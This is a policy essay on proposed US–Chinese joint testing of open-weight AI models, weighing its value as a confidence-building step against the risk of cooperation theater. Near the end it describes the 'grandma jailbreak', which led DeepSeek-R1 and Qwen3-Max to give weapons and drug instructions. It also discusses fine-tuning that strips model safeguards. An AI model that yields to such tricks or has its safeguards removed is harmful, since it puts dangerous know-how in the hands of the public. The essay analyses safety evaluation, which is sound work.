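# Joint US–Chinese testing of public AI models: confidence-building step or cooperation theater?

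## What joint testing of a public model involves, and where US–China talks stand

Under proposals for joint testing of public AI models, US and Chinese evaluators would run the same tests on the same freely available model and compare their results. This depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Examples include DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Outside testers need the company's help to examine a closed model in any depth, and a rival government's testers would be unlikely to get it, but they can examine an open-weight model without asking the developer.

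Supporters hold that low-stakes work on a public model would let American and Chinese specialists get to know one another and build common methods, which they would need if their governments ever wanted to check each other's compliance with a serious agreement. Critics answer that an exercise involving no secrets requires no sacrifice, so both governments could take credit for acting responsibly while changing nothing. People in Washington were already divided over whether to talk to Beijing about AI at all. Semafor reported in May 2026 that some saw value in a channel but remained wary of trusting China, that others expected a dialogue to backfire, and that the split did not follow party lines.

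### A minimal exercise

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A minimal joint evaluation would have six steps.

The teams first agree on the exact model files to test. A name such as "Qwen" covers many releases, and altered copies circulate widely, including versions compressed for smaller machines and versions retrained to stop refusing requests. A large model comes as many files, including one that sets how a user's message is formatted before it reaches the model, so each team computes a cryptographic hash of every file it downloaded. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. If all the hashes match, the teams hold the same model. Matching hashes don't prove that either team ran those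 files, which is one reason for the teams to look at each other's records later.

Next the teams agree on the tests and the settings, which can change the scores substantially. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in one try out of five. A team that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20%, while a team that allows ten and counts any success will record about 89%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The teams also have to agree on the standing instructions that come before each question, the degree of randomness in the answers, the permitted length, the tools available, the language and the grading rule. Several of these choices are part of elicitation, the evaluators' term for the prompting, tools and extra effort used to get a model's best performance. Without an agreed level of effort, the teams can't tell whether a low score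 reflects a weak model or a half-hearted test.

Each team then runs the tests on its own computers with its own staff, so nobody needs to visit a foreign laboratory. The teams can swap hashes of their result files before the files themselves, to keep either from adjusting its figures after seeing the other's.

Then they exchange logs, the full records of all questions, answers, tool uses and scores. This step could make a harmless exercise harmful, because each side could learn from the logs how the other tests models, as well as how the model behaves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that American and Chinese experts comparing their testing practices should not explain how they try to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. A first exercise would therefore probably stick to published questions or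 to subjects of little military interest, which would somewhat limit what it could teach about serious dangers.

The teams then explain the differences between their results, some of which will be due to chance. If both put the same 200 questions to the model once, and it gets about 60% right, chance can leave their scores up to ten percentage points apart. A bigger gap needs another explanation, which the teams can look for by rerunning the disputed questions and changing one setting at a time. The cause may be a translation, a strict grader or a difference in the software that runs the model. Because both teams have the model's weights, either can repeat the other's run from start to finish.

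Finally, they publish a report with the plan, the results and any remaining disagreements, but leave out prompts that would help someone misuse the model.

### Unilateral, parallel and joint testing

Governments already test each other's public models without a joint arrangement. In unilateral testing, one country examines a model under its own plan and doesn't have to justify its method to anyone. CAISI, the US government's testing body, has done this in its reports on Chinese models. In parallel testing, each country tests separately but shares some information about its methods or findings with the other. Joint testing requires the countries to follow a common plan for testing the same model and to compare their results.

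The practical advantage of joint testing is that institutes can find out why their results differ. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both test how readily a Qwen model helps with a cyberattack, and the American figure is twice as high. If they tested unilaterally, a reader can learn almost nothing from the gap, since the teams may have used different versions, questions and numbers of attempts. If the institutes have described their methods to each other in parallel talks, they can guess at the reason. They need a shared plan and shared logs to find it. Joint testing is also harder politically, because each side has to agree to a plan that the other helped write.

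The line between joint and parallel testing is not sharp. Two institutes that happen to use the same public benchmark have not tested jointly, and an exercise described as joint is close to parallel testing if the teams exchange only their final scores.

### Who would do the testing

The obvious American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both governments created new institutes for this work, and both institutes run their own tests of models, including for abilities that could assist a biological or cyber attack. Britain is not part of the US–China talks, but its institute could join an exercise as a third laboratory or help settle a disputed result.

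In the autumn of 2026, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and stop buying them, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). If the order extends to research machines, a test of a DeepSeek model might need an exemption.

CAISI and UK AISI also belong to the International Network, a group of government testing bodies that has run several joint exercises among its members. China is not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the ten founders who met in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. Why China did not join is unclear. It had no official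 institute to send at the time, and observers wondered whether the organizers had wanted only like-minded partners, or whether Chinese officials had feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

China presented its counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. It is a network of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its job differs from CAISI's. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that its main function was to represent China in conversations abroad. As of June 2025, it did not itself test advanced models and showed few signs of taking on such duties at home. Its leaders had credibly claimed government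 support, though the exact relationship was uncertain, and its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Singer, Elmgren and Guest thought Beijing backed it mostly out of a wish to take part in global discussions. They also noted that it gave a platform to experts who appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, so it could have sincere members even if Beijing built it for show abroad.

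An American team that wanted to compare logs would have to deal with CnAISDA's members. In an earlier paper, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest surveyed these members and identified two as the most promising partners for evaluation work. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its Fangsheng platform checks models' answers for gender bias, violent content and offenses against "public order and morality", and one of its benchmarks apparently looks for outputs in which a model appeals for its own rights. The other is Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute that exists mainly to advance Chinese AI. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and has published SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical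 and cyber weapons.

SALAD-Bench overlaps with what the American and British institutes look for, but much of Fangsheng does not. A joint test would have to start from that overlap, and even there each side might not know how good the other's work is. Singer and colleagues remarked that the quality and nature of the Chinese evaluations are sometimes unclear. Language is another difficulty. As DigiChina pointed out, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials have long used it for concerns, including political ones, that an American evaluator would not consider part of AI safety.

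### Confidence-building and theater

A confidence-building measure is a limited step that rivals take to reduce misunderstanding and make later cooperation easier. The term comes from Cold War diplomacy, where a typical example was advance notice of large military maneuvers. Such measures require little trust at the start and are meant to build more, though they leave the rivalry in place.

Cooperation theater is joint activity that earns its participants credit for cooperating but changes neither their conduct nor what they know of each other. When it is announced, it can look identical to a confidence-building step. A workable test is to ask later whether the exercise changed what either side knows, does or can do next.

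Knowledge counts if the participants could not have got it by working alone. Two institutes learn nothing by confirming a score already on the developer's website. If the American team discovers that Chinese testers get far better performance from the same model by prompting it differently, it learns about both the model and the testers. A change in conduct might be a revised test procedure, or a developer's repair of a flaw that the exercise exposed. What the participants can do next is harder to observe, but evidence of it includes a protocol that works again on a more sensitive model, or named specialists who still answer each other's messages after the official meetings end.

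An exercise has to be compared with what would have happened without it, and the comparison needs time because a judgment at the closing press conference would miss most of the effects, good or bad. An exercise can pass without achieving its own goals. Two teams that fail to reconcile their results but find out why have done better than two that publish an agreed statement with no specific findings.

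An announcement alone is poor evidence that a measure will build confidence, because governments can set up a hotline and then not answer it. In September 2026, when Washington proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, the Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani agreed that it could serve as an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but questioned whether they would use it effectively. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports his view and also describes how American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

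### The talks from 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese presidents agreed to start a formal AI dialogue when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. American officials said the meeting would deal with risk and security and did not aim at technical or other cooperation, according to The Decoder's *US and China to hold AI safety talks*. The two delegations also seem to have come for different reasons. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the dialogue as a specialized channel for managing risk, while China saw it more as one way to support the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

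Later in 2024 the two countries agreed on the importance of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The governments had planned a second round of official talks, but according to Fudan University it did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Experts kept meeting in Track II dialogues, where they do not represent their governments. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) describes one round in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 participants worked through scenarios, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control". A joint test plan would need that kind of groundwork, but exchanging logs would be much harder than discussing terms.

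The official channel reopened in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry said after the visit that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, which is hard to achieve with open-weight models because anyone can download them.

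Some Chinese scholars wanted more technical content. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, collected their proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging evaluation methods but warned that China would not let the United States bring it into a framework that Washington alone had defined. A joint testing plan that CAISI wrote and a Chinese laboratory merely carried out would not meet her condition. Neither scholar spoke for the government.

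Bessent had predicted talks within four to eight weeks. They came after about four months, and relations did not improve in the meantime. On September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. Beijing called the charge groundless. Some of the models that American and Chinese teams would most naturally test together therefore come from the accused companies.

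Even so, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, and China's commerce ministry counted the AI discussion in that round of trade consultations as the first dialogue of the new series, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Treasury led the American side, with AI as one item beside tariffs, whereas security officials and diplomats had led it in Geneva in 2024.

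Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a China–US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, but does not mention testing. The White House text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same and also omits testing, but it promises the next exchange "by November" and calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

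Testing reached the agenda before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18–19. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods could support parallel testing, but Bessent was referring to models that are not yet public. Chinese expectations were different. In early October, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had set out three directions for the November talks, none of which was joint testing: common categories of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a broader framework with room for more countries.

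The AI result that Bessent announced after Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By late November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is less clear what became of the separate exchange on risks and testing. On November 24, after the summit had ended, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. As of early December, public reporting does not establish whether officials held the dialogue, alongside the leaders' meeting or on another date, or whether anyone there raised joint testing.

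No joint test of an AI model by the US and Chinese governments is publicly known. The closest thing on the official record is Bessent's statement that he expected the two sides to compare their methods.

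## The case for starting with models anyone can download

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous AI, each would want to check that the other was complying, but most of what an inspector would need to see is secret, including unreleased models, training records and the insides of data centers. Supporters of joint testing therefore propose starting with open-weight models, and different writers have made parts of the case for doing so. Both countries already have the weights, so they can test these models without giving any up, and can rerun each other's tests instead of taking the results on trust. Both also want open models to thrive and would lose if a disaster discredited them. Supporters expect that specialists who regularly work on these models together will get to know one another and agree on common definitions. The governments can then attempt harder things,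 such as checking limits on closed models.

Both sides hold the weights and can repeat a test, which is a fact about the technology and would remain true even if the two governments stopped speaking. It has limits, since the largest models need expensive hardware to run and testing a downloaded model doesn't show what else its developer is building. Both governments have said they want open models to thrive, but the claim that they do is also partly a guess about how they will behave when the successful open model is the other country's. The claims about contacts, definitions and later cooperation are predictions about governments.

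### Loke and Casper's argument

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper made the case most fully in The Wire China in June 2026, a few weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing. Loke studies China's AI governance as a research fellow at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Casper is a computer scientist who was about to join the Harvard Kennedy School.

The first argument for starting with open-weight models is the risk they pose. Their users face little or no oversight, and researchers with limited computing budgets have shown that they can improve such models and direct them toward biological or cyber harm. Open models were also only a few months behind the best closed ones, which had just gained serious hacking abilities with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Similar abilities could therefore soon be free to download, and national borders would do little to contain them. China blocks Hugging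 Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, yet 41% of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies.

The same openness lets researchers anywhere check whether an open-weight model meets a standard, so the two countries would need neither "blind trust" nor special infrastructure. Loke and Casper consider such easy verification rare in international AI governance, and it is the main reason they would start with open-weight models.

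Loke and Casper also argue that both governments have an interest in open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and China has long treated them as central to its industrial strategy, especially since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. A serious incident would probably provoke a public backlash in both countries and hurt the open-model business, which is why Loke and Casper write that open-weight AI "doesn't need a 'Chernobyl Moment'". They add that open models create value wherever people use them, which makes it harder to count one country's progress as the other's loss. Regulators in both countries had also begun to pay attention. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, had urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and CAISI was testing open models, including DeepSeek's.

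Loke and Casper propose starting with a bilateral technical working group. Policy and technical experts, advised by leading AI developers in each country, would meet regularly to share their main concerns and best practices. If that went well, the group could contribute to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and give the two countries a place to clear up misunderstandings. Eventually it could help prepare for "red lines", meaning abilities or risks that neither country would allow, and these would cover closed models as well as open ones. Loke and Casper want the work to start soon because they expect rules that each country writes alone to become much harder to align as the models spread and improve.

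This is close to a joint testing program, but a working group can share concerns for years without ever running the same test on the same model. Joint tests can also go on without producing a standard. The group would probably need joint tests once it tried to apply a standard. Suppose it agreed that a high-risk open model must not help a novice write working malware. An American and a Chinese laboratory would then have to download the next Qwen or gpt-oss release and decide whether it passes. If they had never compared methods, their first disagreement could easily look like bad faith.

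In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) came closer to joint testing by proposing that researchers from both countries compare data on how models fail and then hold joint red-team exercises, in which they deliberately try to misuse advanced models. This work would take place under academic or multilateral arrangements that protect intellectual property. Supporters of talks also disagree about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes that goal.

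The shared interest in open models is the shakiest part of the argument. Loke and Casper acknowledge that Beijing values open models partly because they blunt American chip export controls, that American officials fear losing control of the technology, and that either side might be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon. Events since June have strengthened those doubts. Washington issued an order against DeepSeek's products, although Global Times pointed out that Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its own cloud customers. American officials have also considered extra security reviews of Chinese open-weight systems. In China, a national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude. It may be more accurate to say that each government wants its own country's open models to thrive.

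The fear of an incident holds up better, because a model that helps someone build a weapon endangers whoever the weapon is used against. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* cites a risk evaluation in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models, and treats this as a reason for Washington to develop shared practices with China. An American official could instead see the result as a reason for a ban, which would keep Kimi off government computers but wouldn't take the weights away from a terrorist who had already downloaded them. Only the developer can make the next version safer before it is released.

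### What Chinese advocates want

Chinese scholars have made a related argument, though they mostly discuss exchanging methods and rarely single out open-weight models. Their views are not government policy.

In May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asked the two countries to support "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing" (Xiao, 2026, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*). By September she had a more specific plan. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and she saw room for the two sides to converge on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before a model's release, and ways to classify risks and report incidents.

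Many of her proposals concern the conditions for such work. Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and she would like them to have safe venues, online or in third countries, where they can compare methods and disagree openly without fearing travel problems later or trouble for their employers. She also asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She thinks the main obstacles are political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings. She also criticizes Beijing for calling for substantive technical engagement without publishing its own agenda, which has left Washington to propose many of the topics.

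An American who offered joint tests as the natural first step, however, would be giving them a higher priority than Xiao does. She expects the earliest cooperation to be against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and she thinks goodwill would be easiest to show on matters such as protecting children and helping workers whose jobs AI changes. She puts evaluation under a separate heading, the malfunction of advanced systems.

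Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao reaches a similar position from arms control. Nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much near-term transparency, and problems of verification and trust complicate talks about them. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) therefore recommends going as far as possible in less sensitive areas first. He suggests, among other things, a common framework for assessing risks and sorting them into tiers. He hopes that working on risk will lead the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

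Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, would go further. Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, calls for joint approaches to safety assessment and red-teaming and for regular dialogue on mutual recognition of standards. Mutual recognition normally means that each country accepts the other's tests as valid in its own market. American officials would probably notice that this would be of considerable commercial value to Chinese developers who face bans and security reviews in the United States.

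Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity, which would already rule out a plan written by Washington alone. In aisafetychina's survey of expert opinion, she added two conditions. Cooperation should stick to high-risk issues, and governments should not use AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI or open-source models as security threats. A joint test that mainly produced evidence for restricting Qwen would break the second condition. She also wants developing countries involved. The World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes, published an expert report in November 2025 that also favored wider participation. The report noted that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety evaluations and proposed shared testing tools and platforms under a structure centered on the United Nations, according to AI Safety in China. These scholars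 might accept a two-country exercise as a beginning, but several of them would not want it to stay limited to two countries.

### How much common ground there is on testing

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an Oxford-based project, compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find common ground. It sets aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing quarrels. Its first recommendation is that the two governments strengthen their official dialogue on security matters, including how to evaluate models for "dangerous capabilities". It also suggests talks on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, either in an existing body such as the International Organization for Standardization or in a new one. None of its four recommendations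 singles out open-weight models.

They found only partial agreement on evaluation. A longer version of the study, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), rated the overlap as moderate: both sides wanted standardized tests, but the contents of their tests differed. The evidence is also from 2024 and earlier, before Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day the first version appeared. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, described much the same gap in a November 2025 report, which AI Safety in China summarized. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks used similar techniques, but foreign ones concentrated on extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focused more on whether a model complied with domestic laws, policies and values.

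Scientists agree more readily than governments do in official documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, all in a personal capacity. None of the listed contributors is from CAISI.

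The agenda uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that competitors can share at little risk to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. It lists evaluations of dangerous capabilities, thresholds for unacceptable risk and the management of risks from open-weight models among these areas. It also calls for evaluation reports to record the model version, the elicitation procedure and most of the other settings that two teams would have to agree on before a joint test.

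The Singapore Consensus identifies a problem with open-weight models that no country has solved. A bad actor can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to strip out its safeguards or teach it something dangerous. A realistic test has to include this kind of fine-tuning, but evaluators seldom do it, and they have no settled way to estimate the worst that a determined person could achieve. The best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Filtering biohazard material out of the training data worked better, and in one experiment it made a model more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after the main training. Two laboratories could each retrain their own copy of a public model and compare how long its safeguards lasted. The research would be useful even to a government that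 expected nothing from the diplomacy, though detailed retraining recipes would be too dangerous to publish.

Some of the apparent agreement among these sources comes from their shared contributors. Loke helped write the Oxford list, and both she and Siddiqui contributed to the Singapore document, which Casper helped lead. The Chinese contributors are better evidence of wider support, but they endorsed research priorities, which doesn't commit them, let alone their government, to a bilateral testing program.

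Some direct evidence supports the prediction that regular contact produces common definitions. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and in 2024 they published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. They updated it in January 2026, so the work outlasted a change of president and a long freeze in official talks. Yaqi Li's China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology. Li also points out that no mechanism carries its definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency.

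Joint testing might shorten that path, because CAISI is part of NIST and its staff would use the definitions themselves. But agreement between testers would not determine what their governments do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that neither country has a single institution with clear authority to evaluate advanced models, and argued that cooperation needs bodies on both sides that can define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. Supporters usually cite examples from the Cold War as evidence that technical contact has led rivals to verification.

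### What working together adds

Either country can test downloadable models alone, and both do, which raises the question of what a joint exercise would add. The Carnegie Endowment wants the two governments to begin by discussing how to test for extreme risks, but it also gives an example of similar findings reached without a joint test. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for such risks, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said the results resembled what his company had found.

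Supporters can reply that separate results are hard to compare, as CAICT's work illustrates. In November 2025 it published its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes, according to AI Safety in China. An American evaluator could download the same models, but would still need to know how CAICT defined a non-expert, what it accepted as working code, and where it drew the line between medium and high risk. Some of the answers may be in its report, and running a few of the tests together would help settle the rest. Each country would then find the other's separate tests easier to interpret, including tests of other models.

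A second team can also find weaknesses that the first missed. The Singapore Consensus emphasizes that evaluators can report only the worst behavior they managed to produce, and that the true worst case may be worse. Suppose each of two teams finds 60% of a model's dangerous weaknesses. If they search independently, they will find about 84% between them, because the chance that both miss a given weakness is 16%. If they use identical methods, they may find the same 60% twice. This is a reason to let the teams search in their own ways before they compare notes, and to include Chinese-language prompts, which an American team might handle badly. The governments could get part of this benefit by publishing their findings separately, but they would be least willing to publish the most serious weaknesses.

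Each government can find out a great deal alone about how dangerous an open model is, so the objection does succeed against the claim, which supporters sometimes imply, that they need to cooperate to do this. But neither can learn alone how competent the other's testers are, whether those testers will answer a difficult question about their own results, or whether the two sides mean the same thing by a failed test. They would learn most about this from a test on which they expect to disagree, such as a test of how much retraining it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

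## The case that it would be cooperation theater

Sceptics would expect officials to avoid any test on which the two teams might disagree. Officials could choose an older model and questions that would embarrass nobody, then announce a success whatever the specialists had learned. Most of the published criticism concerns US–China talks on AI in general, so some of it needs adapting to joint testing. But a test of a public model would be unusually easy to stage, because neither government would have to hand over a secret, admit an inspector or change a law.

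Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organization GovAI, described the sceptics' view in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Sceptics point out that Chinese negotiators have reason to concede very little in direct talks. Kimmel adds that officials in both capitals may "want to talk but do nothing". They may need something agreeable to announce after a tense summit, want their country to look like a responsible power, or hope to delay binding rules. A joint test could also help both governments answer critics at home.

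### What each government could gain

Officials need something to announce whenever the two presidents meet. The May 2026 summit was probably the first of four that year, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the channel for AI incidents gave both sides a result to publish. In November the result was the agreement on military AI. A joint test would fit this calendar well. It sounds technical and costs little, and two small teams could finish it between summits.

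The two governments could also use a joint test to claim different kinds of credit. On the first day of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Beijing could present itself as the responsible party while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach. Chinese diplomats could show a joint test to the 29 countries in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, and American officials could cite it as proof that voluntary testing is enough.

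Delay would also be useful to both governments. Kimmel thinks that drawn-out negotiations suit China in some areas because they preserve the status quo, and CSIS sees Beijing as trying to gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. A testing program would give Chinese officials a reason to ask Washington to postpone restrictions that might disrupt it. Xiao Qian's request for no new sanctions just before a dialogue is sensible if the talks are serious, but it would benefit Beijing even if they weren't. Washington has its own reasons to stall. In the week of the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. An administration that opposes such rules could claim that a modest exercise with China was enough.

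In September a group of House Democrats publicly urged the US administration to pursue AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026), while other members of Congress distrust any such contact. With a joint test of a public model, officials could tell supporters of diplomacy that they were cooperating and tell skeptics that they had given nothing away. Chinese officials could offer similar assurances to scientists who worry about catastrophic risks and to commentators who see American safety proposals as a trap.

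The Geneva talks of May 2024 show that official praise for a meeting is weak evidence that it achieved anything. The talks ended without a joint statement or a single cooperation project, as Geopolitechs noted, yet the Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Explanations for the poor result differ. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Asia Society blamed a lack of technical capacity and authority on both sides. None of this proves that either government would act in bad faith. Under either account, both delegations may have meant what they said but prepared for different meetings.

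Publicity and substance may also go together. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, argued that Trump wanted visible results before the midterm elections, that Xi wanted time and recognition, and that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability". She still didn't consider the May summit "merely empty theater", because it set up standing boards on trade and investment. Governments can delay or quietly revise a promised purchase, but a standing body keeps negotiators meeting. If she is right, a single joint test would be worth much less than the first in a regular series, even if the two looked identical at the time.

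### A poll of thirteen insiders

Kimmel also asked people with experience of US–China talks to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were participants in Track II work on AI safety. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

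Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an understanding with China. The other was using new models to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, nuclear risk again scored high, as did chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, and the risks from non-state actors.

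Kimmel names only these five of the twelve topics, and joint evaluation of models is not among them. It could have been one of the other seven, since some of the twelve came from the Oxford project's list of promising subjects, which includes evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. The poll therefore does not directly show how respondents viewed joint testing. But a joint test could examine how readily a public model helps with a biological or chemical attack, and both topics related to that question scored well.

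Thirteen people are too few to support fine distinctions. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, which could push a borderline topic past the 50% line. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and the official group included no Chinese negotiators. The gap between the two groups is more interesting, but it has at least two plausible explanations. People who have watched official talks collapse may be better judges of what governments will do, or people who attend Track II meetings may know more about the technology, though they also chose to spend time on these meetings and probably believe in them.

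Kimmel favors talks. Critics complain of slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier Chinese commitments, the copying of American models, the spread of open-weight models and the authoritarian values built into some of them. Kimmel considers these fair points but doesn't think they make cooperation on safety hopeless. Export controls can stay in the economic talks, and Washington can protect itself in other ways on censorship, where the two sides will never agree. A working group could then address dangers to both countries, starting with sharing information, which would require little of either side, before moving on to "genuine technical and political cooperation". Skeptics doubt that this second step would follow, because nothing in the plan obliges either government to take it and both would already have received most of the credit for the first.

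### Judging Beijing by its record

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, didn't see how talks could be useful. He told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Two other senators were more open to talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, wanted to hear the details first, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach.

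In late 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued that foreigners should measure Beijing's promises against safety failures they can observe. His group got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax with the "grandma jailbreak", a trick in which the user wraps a forbidden request in a sentimental story. OpenAI had long since blocked the trick, and it closed the group's accounts after a single attempt. Colville asked why a country with so many AI rules was doing worse on a basic problem than one with hardly any.

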